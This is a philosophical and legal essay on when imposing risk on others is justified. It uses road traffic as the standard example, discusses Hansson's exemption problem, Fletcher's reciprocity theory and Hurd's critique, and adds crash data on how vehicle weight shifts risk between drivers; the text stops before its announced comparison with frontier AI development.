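# Road traffic as the standard example of fairly exchanged risk, and how frontier AI development compares

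## Why imposing risk needs a justification, and why traffic is the usual example

Risk imposition is any act or practice that gives other people some chance of harm, whether or not harm follows. Someone who drives to work imposes risk on the people along the route. Someone who burns coal to heat a house or makes a slice of toast also imposes risk on others, but much less. Philosophers who ask when such conduct is permissible, and lawyers who ask who should pay when it causes harm, often use road traffic as their standard example. Drivers endanger one another, and all of them benefit from the freedom to drive. This arrangement seems fair at first glance, and explaining why it is fair might also explain what makes other risks acceptable.

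The next sections set out this argument, check its premises against the facts of traffic, and discuss who should bear the loss when a careful driver injures someone. They then identify the features of traffic that the argument depends on and examine which of them frontier AI development shares. Frontier AI development here means the training and release of the most capable general-purpose AI models by a small number of companies.

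### Risk and risk imposition

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five technical senses of the word "risk", two of which matter here. Engineers often mean the probability of an unwanted event. Professional risk analysts usually mean its statistical expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. In this sense, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten people is a risk of 0.01 deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) says this second usage entered risk analysis with an influential 1975 study of reactor safety.

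Neither sense quite suits a moral argument. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) uses the word for any realistic possibility of harm that falls short of certainty, whether or not anyone can quantify it, because the evidence for a precise number is often missing. Hansson goes further and objects that risks do not simply exist. He argues that people take, run or impose them, and that it matters which. A woman who risks her own life to make a fortune does something quite different from one who risks her neighbour's life for the same fortune at the same odds. This difference explains the interest in risk imposition, which *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) defines as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else.

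### The dilemma

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, starts from this case because nobody is harmed, yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the man, and the state could rightly punish him. The natural explanation is that people have a right not to be endangered, as well as a right not to be harmed.

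A right of this kind, if unqualified, would forbid all driving and almost all cooking. A driver slightly raises the chance that a car kills each pedestrian in town, and making toast can start a fire that kills a neighbour, though Smith puts the chance of that in the order of one in billions. But if nobody has any right against such risks, an act with a small enough chance of harm needs no justification, whatever the reason for doing it. Steigleder rejects an unqualified right because it would drastically restrict everyone's freedom of action. He also rejects the view that there is no right, because no one who takes rights seriously can treat endangering other people as insignificant.

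*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable when the chance is 1 in 1 billion. The possible harm is the same in both cases. Driving becomes wrong somewhere between those two probabilities, and the problem is to say where and why. Robert Nozick raised the general question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how high the probability of a rights-violating harm must be before imposing that risk itself violates a right.

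Nozick himself saw a difficulty with the obvious reply, which is to apply the right only above some threshold of probability. In the natural rights tradition, stealing a single penny violates the owner's rights. Since the tradition has no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is hard to see how it could provide one for probabilities. Hansson grants that a slight chance of a great harm differs from a slight harm, but he thinks the analogy still holds in the relevant respect, because the threshold would have to come from outside the theory of rights.

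Smith adds two cases that are problems for any threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A man picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and fires at the sleeper. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but his conduct is still outrageous. In the second case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream runs a 1 in a million chance. A threshold between those two figures protects the neighbour and none of the million, which makes the river look like the better choice. Yet the expected number of victims is 0.001 for the pond and 1 for the river. If the individual risks are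 independent, the chance that using the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64). This case is closer to traffic than the first, because a driver also spreads a tiny chance of death over many people.

### Where the main moral theories run into difficulty

Hansson thinks moral philosophers developed their theories around cases where the outcome of each act is known, and left uncertain cases to decision theorists. In his view, each of the main families of moral theory handles uncertainty poorly as a result.

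Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences. In one version only the actual outcome matters, so an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced before a very heavy transport, at a 50 per cent risk of collapse, acts rightly if the bridge holds. That doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand. The standard version therefore multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and prefers the act with the highest total. This works well for the two drivers, since a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone counts as a hundred million times as bad as a 1 in 1 billion chance, and the benefit of an ordinary journey could plausibly outweigh the second but not the first. It also suits traffic because road accidents are so numerous that chance variations average out, and a rule that lowers the expected number of deaths will fairly reliably lower the actual number. Hansson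 accepts this statistical reasoning for traffic but denies that it covers unique or very rare events.

The sum leaves out who bears the harm. Hansson imagines a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will stop the leak but then has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or they can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so the rule favors sending in the repairman. Hansson claims only that a rational person might refuse because it is unfair to the repairman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with closer totals, a choice between a 0.9 chance of death for one person and a 0.01 chance for each of a hundred. The expected deaths are now 0.9 and 1, and the rule still favors putting the risk on one person. Utilitarianism in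 a wide sense does not require this way of handling uncertainty, so a utilitarian has some room to reply. But the objection does count against adding up expected harm, which is the usual practice in risk analysis.

Theories of rights and duties protect the repairman but have the opposite problem, which the toast and the threshold brought out. That leaves contract theories, which hold that a rule is legitimate if everyone concerned agrees to it. Taken literally, this requirement lets every resident veto anyone else's driving in the town and lets the drivers veto the resident's coal fire, until everyone has blocked everyone else. Hansson calls the result a society of stalemates.

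Contract theorists usually fall back on hypothetical consent and ask what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. John Rawls thought they would choose the arrangement whose worst position is as good as possible. John Harsanyi, who let them assume an equal chance of being anyone, thought they would choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. The two answers can differ sharply over a practice that benefits almost everyone and kills a few. Hansson concludes that the decision rule determines the conclusion of such arguments and the contract contributes little.

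In 2004 he concluded that no solution was available, and philosophers have since tried to find one within each tradition. Steigleder argues that a theory of rights can solve the problem if it also counts the rights of the people who impose risks, so that some kinds of risk should not be generally permitted, while others should not be generally prohibited. Smith distinguishes a conception of risk based on probability from one based on normalcy, and thinks earlier writers paid too much attention to the nature of rights and too little to the nature of risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, uses T. M. Scanlon's version of contract theory to ask what we owe to people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from activities that are risky but very useful to society. His first example is a car whose brakes fail on the way to work.

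### A right that other reasons can override

Hansson starts by proposing that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to a risk of damage to their health or property. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it. He calls the problem of finding the conditions under which other considerations override this right the exemption problem.

Hansson shifts the burden of proof. A conventional risk analyst has to show that a risk, considered as an impersonal quantity, is worth accepting, whereas Hansson requires a reason why this particular person should bear it. He also specifies, in a note, that other considerations can override the right but do not cancel it. This matters in practice because an overridden right, unlike a cancelled one, can still support a claim to precautions beforehand, or perhaps to compensation afterwards.

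He needs a condition that avoids two extremes that *Risk Ethics* describes. Under the collectivist principle, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the benefit outweighs the risk, no matter who receives the benefit. This would let a majority shift its risks onto a few people. Under the individualist principle, the outweighing benefit must go to the exposed person, so a few people who gain nothing from a project can stop it.

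McCarthy holds that every risk imposition, however slight, infringes a right, and that good enough reasons make many of these infringements permissible. Smith objects that people's reasons for imposing everyday risks are mostly trivial, and that if a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right, the right cannot be worth much. Philosophers call this the cheapening of rights. The same objection applies to Hansson's view if the overriding reason has to come from the driver's own errand, which may be a trip to the cinema. He can answer it only if the justification comes from the terms on which people in general endanger one another.

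### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Hansson's (2018) *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* begins by sorting the people whom a risk concerns into decision-makers, beneficiaries and the exposed. One person can hold two or all three of these roles, and a later step in the method looks for ethically problematic combinations. A mountaineer who climbs alone holds all three, and few people would ask her to justify herself to anyone. In the revolver case, the man with the gun decides and gets any enjoyment there is, while the sleeper is only exposed to the risk.

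An ordinary driver among other ordinary drivers decides to make a journey, benefits by getting where she wants to be, and faces a risk of death from the cars around her. She holds all three roles, and so does every other driver. This largely explains why writers use the example. A driver cannot complain that other people took the gains and left her with the danger, and she can hardly object to the danger without objecting to her own conduct.

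However, the person who decides to take a risk, the person who benefits and the person who bears the danger are not always the same. When one car overtakes another, the first driver makes the decision and saves the time, while the second bears much of the danger. This balances out only over driving as a general practice, because the second driver is free to overtake someone else another day. Even then, drivers decide only in part, since legislators and engineers have already set the speed limits and designed the junctions.

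Writers also use the example in two different ways. Hansson and Steigleder use driving to show that an unqualified right against risk is too strict. This requires only that driving is sometimes permissible, though an opponent could accept the strict right and conclude that people should give up cars. (Steigleder would answer that drivers have rights too, and that their freedom is also at stake.) Writers also use traffic as a model, arguing that it is acceptable because of how it distributes danger and benefit, so other activities with the same distribution are acceptable as well. This second argument requires more than the first, because it depends on a correct account of the distribution. It also doesn't support activities that distribute risk differently.

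Hansson gives the example of a factory that pollutes a village somewhere in Sweden. Its economic advantages to the whole population exceed the total health risk from its emissions, and its owners decide to run it. People all over the country share the advantages, while the villagers bear the entire health risk and get a much smaller share of the advantages. Suppose that the factory and a busy road shorten the same number of lives and produce the same total benefit. An analyst who only adds up expected harm and benefit will find no difference between them. But the villagers can complain, as one driver cannot complain about another, that they run the risk while others decided on it and took most of the gain.

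Even on a public road, some people may bear a risk that others chose and benefit from. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 threw rocks at the self-driving cars that Google was testing in their streets and slashed the tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. The company chose to run the trial and stood to profit from it, while her family bore the risk whether or not they ever wanted a ride.

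## The argument that traffic risk is fair because it is exchanged

Ordinary drivers get something in return for the risk they bear, since each of them may drive too, whereas the mother in Chandler got nothing in return for the risk to her son. The American legal scholar George Fletcher and Hansson both built theories on exchanges of this kind. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), Fletcher examined when someone who injures another person must compensate them, and he concluded that one ordinary driver owes another nothing. Hansson concluded that people may expose one another to risk if the exposure is part of a fair system from which each exposed person gains.

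### Fletcher and equal security

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Fletcher thought it contained two rival ideas. Under the paradigm of reasonableness, judges weigh the costs and benefits of the defendant's risk to society as a whole, and the victim gets nothing if the benefits are larger. Under the paradigm of reciprocity, which Fletcher favoured, judges compare only the risks that the two parties imposed on each other. The victim can recover if the defendant's risk was clearly greater than her own and of a different order. If the risks were roughly equal, she bears the loss herself as a hazard of living among other people, which is why Fletcher writes that "if we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving."

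He illustrates the difference with aircraft. Two planes flying near each other endanger each other equally, so after a mid-air crash one side pays only if its pilot flew carelessly or its owner neglected the plane. If a plane falls on a house, the owner of the plane pays even if nobody was careless, because people in houses pose no danger to planes overhead. The American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of American law, had taken the same position in its latest draft.

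Strict liability makes people pay for injuries they cause even without proof that they were careless. Fletcher saw little point in applying it among people who put each other at equal risk. In an English case of the 1860s, water from a landowner's new reservoir broke into an old mine shaft and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The courts made the landowner pay, although he had been entitled to build the reservoir. Fletcher imagined the same reservoir in textile country, among many other mills and dams. Each owner there would threaten the others with flooding, so strict liability would only replace an owner's risk of losing his own property with the risk of having to pay for someone else's. Fletcher did see one argument for shifting such losses anyway, since some owners will suffer more than others in the short run and some can insure more easily. But that argument depends on who can best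 afford a loss, and he wanted to keep lawsuits separate from taxation.

Fletcher derives these results from a principle modelled on John Rawls's first principle of justice, which entitles each person to as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. Fletcher replaces liberty with security, so that each person has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else.

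Replacing liberty with security in the principle creates a difficulty. People need a principle for dividing liberty because one person's liberty often limits another's. But if nobody drove, everyone would be safer from cars, and equally so. Read literally, then, the principle is fully satisfied only in a world without cars. Fletcher can avoid this result through his idea of waiver. He argues that a person who takes up driving gives up some security to pursue a riskier activity, and that judges may hold her to that when another driver injures her. The reason drivers must put up with one another therefore depends on each driver's decision to drive as well as on equal security.

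Fletcher also does not think that people may stop an activity because it leaves them less secure than others. In his view, society may need to distribute risk unequally, and the injured person's remedy is compensation. His theory gives a reason why one careful driver cannot claim damages from another, but he does not set out to prove that either was entitled to drive.

### Hansson and the exchange of unlike risks

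Hansson addresses that question as an instance of his exemption problem. He rejects the individualist principle because it would stop all car traffic. He and the strangers who drive around Stockholm gain nothing from each other's driving, but drivers can trade permissions. In return for letting others drive and endanger him, he writes, "I am allowed to drive a car" and to endanger them in the same way. He adds that "we may suppose" everyone benefits. This is plausible for most drivers, but he gives no evidence for it, and his argument requires that each person benefit, not only drivers on average.

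He draws from this the rule that a person may be exposed to a risk if it brings her a benefit that outweighs it, or if it is part of a system in which several people face the same risk and whose benefits to her outweigh the risk.

Hansson finds this rule too narrow because it only lets people exchange risks of the same kind. He imagines two factories far apart, one making product A and the other product B. Each slightly endangers the health of a neighbour who uses only the other factory's product. The neighbours breathe different chemicals, but each gets a useful product whose manufacture endangers the other. Real chains of this kind can be much longer. To allow for such exchanges, Hansson drops the condition that people face the same risk. He requires only that the exposure be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

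This step is larger than the fruit example makes it seem. Drivers endanger each other by their own acts, whereas neither neighbour runs a factory, and each adds to the other's risk only as a customer. The neighbours mainly exchange the burden of putting up with the risk from factories.

The wider rule is too permissive. Suppose one class of workers leads a protected life while another does dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The rule would allow this system because the second class still benefits from it. Hansson therefore adds that the system must be equitable, meaning that each exposed person receives a fair share of the advantages. He calls the result a preliminary proposal and leaves open how large a fair share is.

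For traffic, this final criterion is in one way easier to meet than the rule about shared risks, because a defender of driving can count benefits to people who never drive, such as ambulances and food deliveries. But the defender has to show that the whole arrangement treats each exposed person fairly, and the fact that two drivers endanger each other is not enough to show this. People with different views of fairness will also disagree about whether the arrangement meets the criterion.

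### The argument in steps

Combining the two theories gives the following argument about drivers:

1. Every person has a claim against others that they not expose her to a risk of harm without a justification.
2. Each driver imposes about as much risk on other drivers as they impose on her.
3. Each driver gains more from the practice of driving than the risk from other drivers costs her.
4. Traffic rules and the law of negligence keep the risk of ordinary driving low enough, and similar enough from one driver to the next, for 2 and 3 to be true.
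5. Therefore each driver may expose the others to the risk of ordinary driving, and none of them has a complaint about it.

The conclusion follows only if equal imposition and a net gain are together enough to justify exposing someone to a risk. Fletcher could defend this claim by appealing to waiver, and Hansson by appealing to his criterion. A review of Oberdiek's book about imposing risk in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses recent legal scholarship, contains a more cautious version of the argument. The reviewer thinks it arguably too restrictive to condemn risk impositions very often if the risks are reciprocal and people widely share the benefits.

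Neither Fletcher nor Hansson needs every premise. Fletcher needs equal imposition. He does not need net gain, because he treats the usefulness of an activity as irrelevant to a dispute between two parties. The size of the shared risk does not matter to him either, and he puts motorists, whose risks he calls grave, in the same category as ballplayers, whose risks are minimal. Hansson needs net gain for each person. He does not need equal imposition once he allows people to exchange unlike things, although a very unequal distribution might still fail his test of fairness.

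Fletcher and Hansson both accept that people have some claim against being exposed to risk, which for Fletcher is a right to equal security. The premise about rules gives factual support to the other premises. In Fletcher's theory, the ban on careless driving defines the ordinary level of risk that drivers share, and in Hansson's, traffic rules help keep the risk smaller than the benefit. Someone who uses the whole argument to defend traffic therefore makes stronger factual claims than either Fletcher or Hansson has to make.

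### Pairwise balance, overall balance and net gain

People who call traffic risk "reciprocal" may mean any of three conditions. Pairwise balance means that any two people impose equal risk on each other. Overall balance means that the total risk a person imposes on others equals the total risk others impose on her. Net gain means that her benefit from the practice outweighs the risk others impose on her.

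A person gains from traffic overall only if she is better off than she would be in a world where nobody drives. When everyone else drives, she is exposed to the risk they create whether or not she owns a car. She may therefore gain by driving and still be worse off than she would be without any traffic.

Suppose ten drivers share a road, and each imposes on each of the others a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Each driver then imposes a total risk of 9 in a million and bears the same. Suppose also that each would accept a risk of up to 50 in a million in return for a year's driving. All three conditions then hold. The table shows how small changes to the example can make some conditions fail while others still hold. Its figures are chances of death per million per year, and each driver would still accept up to 50.

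| Arrangement | Pairwise balance | Overall balance | Net gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver imposes 1 on each of the other nine | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The drivers form a ring, and each imposes 9 on the next driver only | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Each driver imposes 10 on each of the other nine | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| One driver imposes 3 on each of the others, who still impose 1 on everyone else | Fails | Fails | Holds |

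Pairwise balance guarantees overall balance, because the totals are sums over pairs. None of the other conditions guarantees another. In the ring, each driver bears as much risk as he imposes, but it comes from someone he never endangers. If each of the ten drivers imposes a risk of 10 on each of the others, each bears 90. The risks are equal, but all ten would be better off giving up their cars. Heidi Hurd's *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003) suggests two possible real examples, speeding on Californian freeways and using a mobile phone at the wheel. Both may be common enough to make the risks symmetrical, though neither does enough good to justify the risk. Fletcher's test would protect such habits from liability, but Hansson's would not.

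In the last arrangement, one driver imposes 27 in total and bears 9, while each of the other nine imposes 9 and bears 11. All ten still gain from driving, but the nine have a complaint against the tenth that they do not have against one another. The total risk imposed and the total risk borne are both 108. The two totals must be equal in any closed group, since every risk one member imposes is borne by another. Drivers therefore always impose as much risk on one another, on average, as they bear, and this average does not show whether the exchange is equal for a particular driver.

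Fletcher switches between pairwise and overall balance without saying so. He defines reciprocal risk in terms of a victim and a defendant who subject each other to roughly the same degree of risk, but he writes that each participant in motoring contributes as much to the community of risk as he suffers from the others. An injured driver in the ring could recover damages under the definition but not under the description of motoring. Overall balance seems to suit real roads better, because most pairs of drivers never meet.

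All these figures are ex ante, meaning they describe people's chances before anyone knows the outcome. Over fifty years each of the original ten drivers bears a risk of about 450 in a million, or 1 in 2,200, and most probably none of them will die from it. If one does, the harm will be unequal even though the drivers' chances were equal.

The same example makes Fletcher's point about strict liability more precise. Suppose the harm is an injury that costs £100,000 rather than a death. If injured drivers bear their own losses, each driver has an expected loss of 90 pence a year. Under strict liability, a driver pays for the injuries she causes other drivers and they pay for the ones they cause her, so her expected loss is again 90 pence, plus her share of the legal costs. The two rules are equivalent only in expectation, and only to the extent that money can compensate for an injury.

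### How the community of risk affects the result

Testing for overall balance requires knowing whose risks count. Fletcher calls such a group a community of risk and places smaller communities inside larger ones. Keeping a dog or cat is a reciprocal risk in the community as a whole, because most people have pets, children or friends who create some danger for the neighbours. Driving is a reciprocal risk among people who drive normally, and careless driving might be reciprocal within the smaller group of careless drivers. Fletcher holds that members of any such community should not have to pay for damage they cause one another.

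The nesting lets him treat strict liability and negligence as applications of one principle. A court compares the risk a wild animal's owner imposes with the everyday risks of the whole community when it holds him strictly liable, and it compares the risk a motorist imposes with that of other motorists when it decides whether he was negligent.

But the result then depends on who is counted, even when the traffic is the same. Suppose an eleventh person never drives, and each of the ten drivers imposes a risk of 1 in a million on him too. If only the drivers count, each imposes 9 in a million and bears 9 in a million. If all eleven people count, each driver imposes 10 and bears 9, while the eleventh person imposes nothing and bears 10.

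Fletcher classifies motoring in both ways. When he explains negligence, he treats it as a pocket of reciprocal risk, but towards the end of the article he lists it with air pollution, oil spills and sonic booms among the useful activities that impose nonreciprocal risks. The two classifications are consistent because the first concerns drivers among themselves and the second concerns pedestrians and other bystanders. It is less clear what he should say when a victim's membership is in doubt. In a footnote he imagines a motorist who runs down a pedestrian walking to his own parked car. The victim is an outsider if risks must occur at the same time to offset one another, but a fellow driver if risks at different times can do so, as the legal scholar Charles Fried held. Fletcher also imagines an ambulance that hits a pedestrian while speeding to rescue another, injured pedestrian, so the victim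 belongs to the class of people the journey was meant to help. He left both cases for further thought.

Fletcher also worried about minorities. He asked whether, if half a farming community sprays its crops from the air, the risk is reciprocal for the other half. A rule that a risk is always nonreciprocal towards someone who does not take part in the activity would require a way to tell when two people are taking part in the same activity, and Fletcher did not know how to decide whether the risk from a car offsets the risk from a bicycle.

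One could instead keep an account for each individual, rather than each community, of all the risks she imposes and bears. The account would have to include her dog and her wood stove as well as her car, and no court could draw it up. Restricting it to driving would make it manageable, but would again require a boundary around the risks that count. Hansson avoids part of this problem because his criterion applies to one exposed person at a time, and whether she gains doesn't depend on the size of the group. But he still has to decide which system must work to her advantage, since a person who loses from road traffic might well gain from her society's risk-taking as a whole.

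### Hurd's critique

Hurd calls Fletcher's article her favourite piece of legal scholarship, but argues that its theory is implausible as a description of the law, morally unattractive and ultimately incoherent.

On Hurd's reading of Fletcher, a person who imposes a nonreciprocal risk enriches himself unfairly by enjoying an activity that endangers others more than they endanger him. But an airline gains nothing from a crash. If it takes unfair advantage of people on the ground, it does so whenever it flies over their houses, and the advantage ends when a plane comes down. Hurd infers that Fletcher ought to demand payment for every nonreciprocal risk, whether or not it leads to an injury. She writes that people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms." Since tort law has never awarded damages for risk alone, she thinks the theory fits the law badly.

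Fletcher partly supports her reading when he calls compensation a surrogate for the right to the same security as others enjoy. But he also writes that a victim has a right to recover for injuries, which suggests a simpler account: the injury gives the victim a claim, and the comparison of risks determines whether the defendant has a defence. If so, a driver can defend himself on the ground that he and the other driver imposed equal risks on each other, but this does not settle whether people who have hurt nobody should be taxed.

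Hurd imagines how such a tax would work. Owners of pit bulls would pay into a fund and owners of poodles would draw from it. To find out whether a particular pit bull owner imposed more risk than he bore, officials would have to count the risks from his neighbour's tractor, pond and store of poison. She grants that this is only an administrative difficulty. The difficulty is smaller for traffic, since she mentions that insurers already charge young men with speeding records more than they charge middle-aged women.

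Hurd considers her conceptual objection far more damaging. If physical events are determined, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch never had any chance of hitting it. A risk is then just a summary of incomplete evidence, and Fletcher has to specify whose evidence counts when a court compares two people's risks. Statistical frequencies are more objective, but using them requires sorting risks into kinds. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that tends to pounce from high places, and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. The two impose the same kind of risk if the kind is "risks from above", and so do people who play golf or keep pigeons. A narrow enough description would make every person's risk a different kind. Hurd sees no principled way to choose between descriptions, and she quotes Fletcher's own doubts about cars and bicycles against him.

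The appeal to determinism is the weaker half of this objection, because it would count equally against the cost-benefit test, which also relies on probabilities, and against the judgment that one road is safer than another. The problem of description is harder to dismiss. Comparing the chance of death or serious injury that each person imposes removes part of it, since the ocelot and the safe then need no common description. But the problem returns when someone has to estimate that chance. A driver belongs to the class of all drivers, the class of drivers her age, and the class of people who use a certain road at night, and each class may have its own accident rate. Two drivers can be equal by one of these rates and unequal by another. The premise that drivers impose equal risks therefore depends on which statistics one chooses. This is a serious limitation, though drivers who come out alike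 on every reasonable choice can still say that their risks are equal.

Fletcher had anticipated the charge of vagueness. In 1972 he conceded that one can classify risks only by judgment, with the help of metaphors and images, but argued that the cost-benefit test is no more exact, because lawyers can add up a risk's consequences only after excluding the unforeseeable ones by definition. In a one-page retrospective, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), he reported that the economic analysts Calabresi, Hirschoff and Posner had also attacked the theory's coherence, and that he had acknowledged some of the theory's difficulties in *The Search for Synthesis in Tort Theory* (1983). Both pieces appeared long before Hurd's article, so neither replies to her.

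Hurd's last objection is moral and bears on the first premise of the traffic argument. She denies that a risk wrongs a person who never learns of it if it never leads to harm. Someone who walks under the hanging safe without noticing it, and gets past before it falls, is no worse off than if it had hung in another street. The man who hung it may be culpable, and the state may have reason to punish him, but in Hurd's technical sense he has wronged nobody. She would presumably say the same about the man who fires a revolver at a sleeper and finds the chamber empty. If she is right, security is not a good that people can divide equally, and drivers who never injure anyone have taken nothing from one another.

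Hurd admits that Fletcher's theory has some explanatory power. Courts hold insane defendants liable for the injuries they cause, even though such people are not blameworthy and cannot be deterred. Fletcher can at least say that they impose greater risks on others than others impose on them. Hurd also admits that she feels outraged when other people seem to endanger her more than she endangers them. She concludes that she may think them culpable, but that she is not entitled to feel wronged.

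Even if one accepts that conclusion, people still have to decide before they set off whether they may drive. Hurd allows that a person can be culpable for taking a risk, for instance if no benefit outweighs it. She mentions nonreciprocity as another possible ground but doubts that it has a clear meaning. A defender of traffic could therefore use equal imposition and net gain to explain why an ordinary driver is not culpable. This revision suits Hansson better than Fletcher. Hansson's criterion concerns what people may do before anyone knows the outcome, and it does not depend on a theory of damages. Fletcher wants the comparison of risks to settle who pays after a crash. If a risk by itself wrongs nobody, he needs another reason why the comparison should settle this.

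## Drivers who impose more risk than others: weight, speed, carelessness and automation

Even people in vehicles impose unequal risks on one another, although equal risk should be easiest to defend in their case because they share the same roads and rules. Some drive drunk or too fast, some drive much heavier vehicles than those around them, and some now ride in cars that no human drives. Each of these makes the risks unequal in a different way.

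### Carelessness as excess risk

Fletcher calls a risk negligent when it "unduly exceeds the bounds of reciprocity" among people who drive normally. Someone who runs a red light, for example, exposes other drivers to a danger they do not impose in return.

In the reciprocity argument, the rules of the road keep drivers' risks similar. They also help to show when one driver imposes more risk than others do, so an injured person doesn't need a survey of how everyone else drives. For example, a car at 40 miles per hour has almost 1.8 times the energy of the same car at 30, because the energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed. If everyone else keeps to 30, the faster driver imposes more risk on them than they impose on him, however skilful he is.

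However, Fletcher's standard is custom, which can drift, as in Hurd's example of speeding on Californian freeways. A legal limit can prevent this drift, but legislators then need a reason other than reciprocity for choosing one limit over another.

Fletcher applies the same idea to careless victims. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was also careless recovers nothing. Fletcher explains this by saying that her carelessness makes the risks reciprocal again, but that works only if both people's carelessness created similar risks. Suppose ordinary driving imposes a risk of 1, the victim's brief inattention raises hers to 2, and the defendant's drunkenness raises his to 20. She has exceeded the norm, but his risk is still ten times hers.

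Excess risk does not always bring liability either. Fletcher discusses a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, and the cab rolled on near a crowd of pedestrians. The risk was plainly excessive, but the court excused the driver because nobody could fairly expect him to stay. Fletcher thinks such an excuse protects the driver without cancelling the victim's right, and he suggests that these victims might have priority in a social insurance scheme.

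Careless driving is too common to treat as an exception. In Ohio crash data for 2017 to 2023, *Modeling injury severity among motor vehicle occupants* found driver impairment in 27.9 per cent of deaths. A good deal of the average risk from human drivers therefore comes from conduct that the reciprocity argument does not justify.

### How weight moves risk from one car to another

A careless driver usually endangers himself along with everyone else, but a driver who chooses a heavier vehicle can make himself safer by making others less safe, even if he drives perfectly.

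The reason is the conservation of momentum. If two cars collide head-on and don't bounce apart, each car's change in speed is the closing speed multiplied by the other car's share of their combined weight. When a 3,000-pound car and a 5,000-pound car collide this way at 40 miles per hour each, the closing speed is 80, so the lighter car's speed changes by 50 miles per hour and the heavier car's by 30. If the cars weighed the same, each would change by 40. The total is 80 in both cases, so the extra weight reduces the change for the heavier car's occupants by 10 miles per hour and increases it for the lighter car's occupants by the same amount.

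*Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) estimates how many deaths heavier vehicles cause, using police crash reports from eight American states and vehicle weights looked up from identification numbers. The data covered 4.8 million collisions, of which about 0.19 per cent were fatal, according to *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the probability of a death in the struck vehicle by 47 per cent. Applied to that baseline, this is an increase from about 1.9 to 2.8 per thousand collisions. The published version (2014) gives a range of 40 to 50 per cent and estimates the accident-related cost to others at $136 billion a year.

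Anderson and Auffhammer checked in three ways whether heavier vehicles cause more deaths or whether aggressive people buy heavy vehicles and then have worse crashes. When two vehicles of equal weight collided, their weight did not predict deaths, although it should have if drivers of heavy vehicles tended to crash more violently. The effect of the striking vehicle's weight persisted when they controlled for make and model, and when they used only the differences in weight that came from the number of people in that vehicle. These checks make a causal reading fairly convincing. The estimate covers only what happens once a collision has occurred, and earlier studies suggest that heavier vehicles also collide more often, so the full effect may be larger.

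Newer figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, show a more complicated pattern. Its *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) covers two-vehicle crashes between vehicles one to four years old. The average vehicle weighed 4,000 pounds, and the effect of adding 500 pounds depended on whether a vehicle was lighter or heavier than average. The figures below are changes in driver deaths per million registered vehicle years.

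| Vehicle gaining 500 pounds | Its own drivers | Drivers of cars it collides with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Under 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | Under 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Under 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Under 1 fewer | 7 more |

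Someone who moves from a very light car to an average one gains a lot of protection and adds little danger for others. Someone who moves from a large pickup to a larger one gains almost nothing and adds the most. (These rates also reflect how far and how fast people drive each type of vehicle, so they do not isolate weight as well as the earlier study.)

The risk a vehicle imposes also depends on its design. Older SUVs and pickups rode up over the crumple zones of the cars they hit, and from 2009 manufacturers lowered the structures that absorb the force. *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, the study behind the IIHS figures, compares how often each type of vehicle killed the driver of a car it collided with. SUVs over 5,000 pounds did so at 1.9 times the rate of cars in 2011–16 and 1.2 times in 2017–22. For pickups, the ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.9. Much of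 the inequality in risk between drivers therefore came from a design fault that manufacturers could correct, although pickups are still much more dangerous to car drivers than other cars are.

### The race to buy heavier cars

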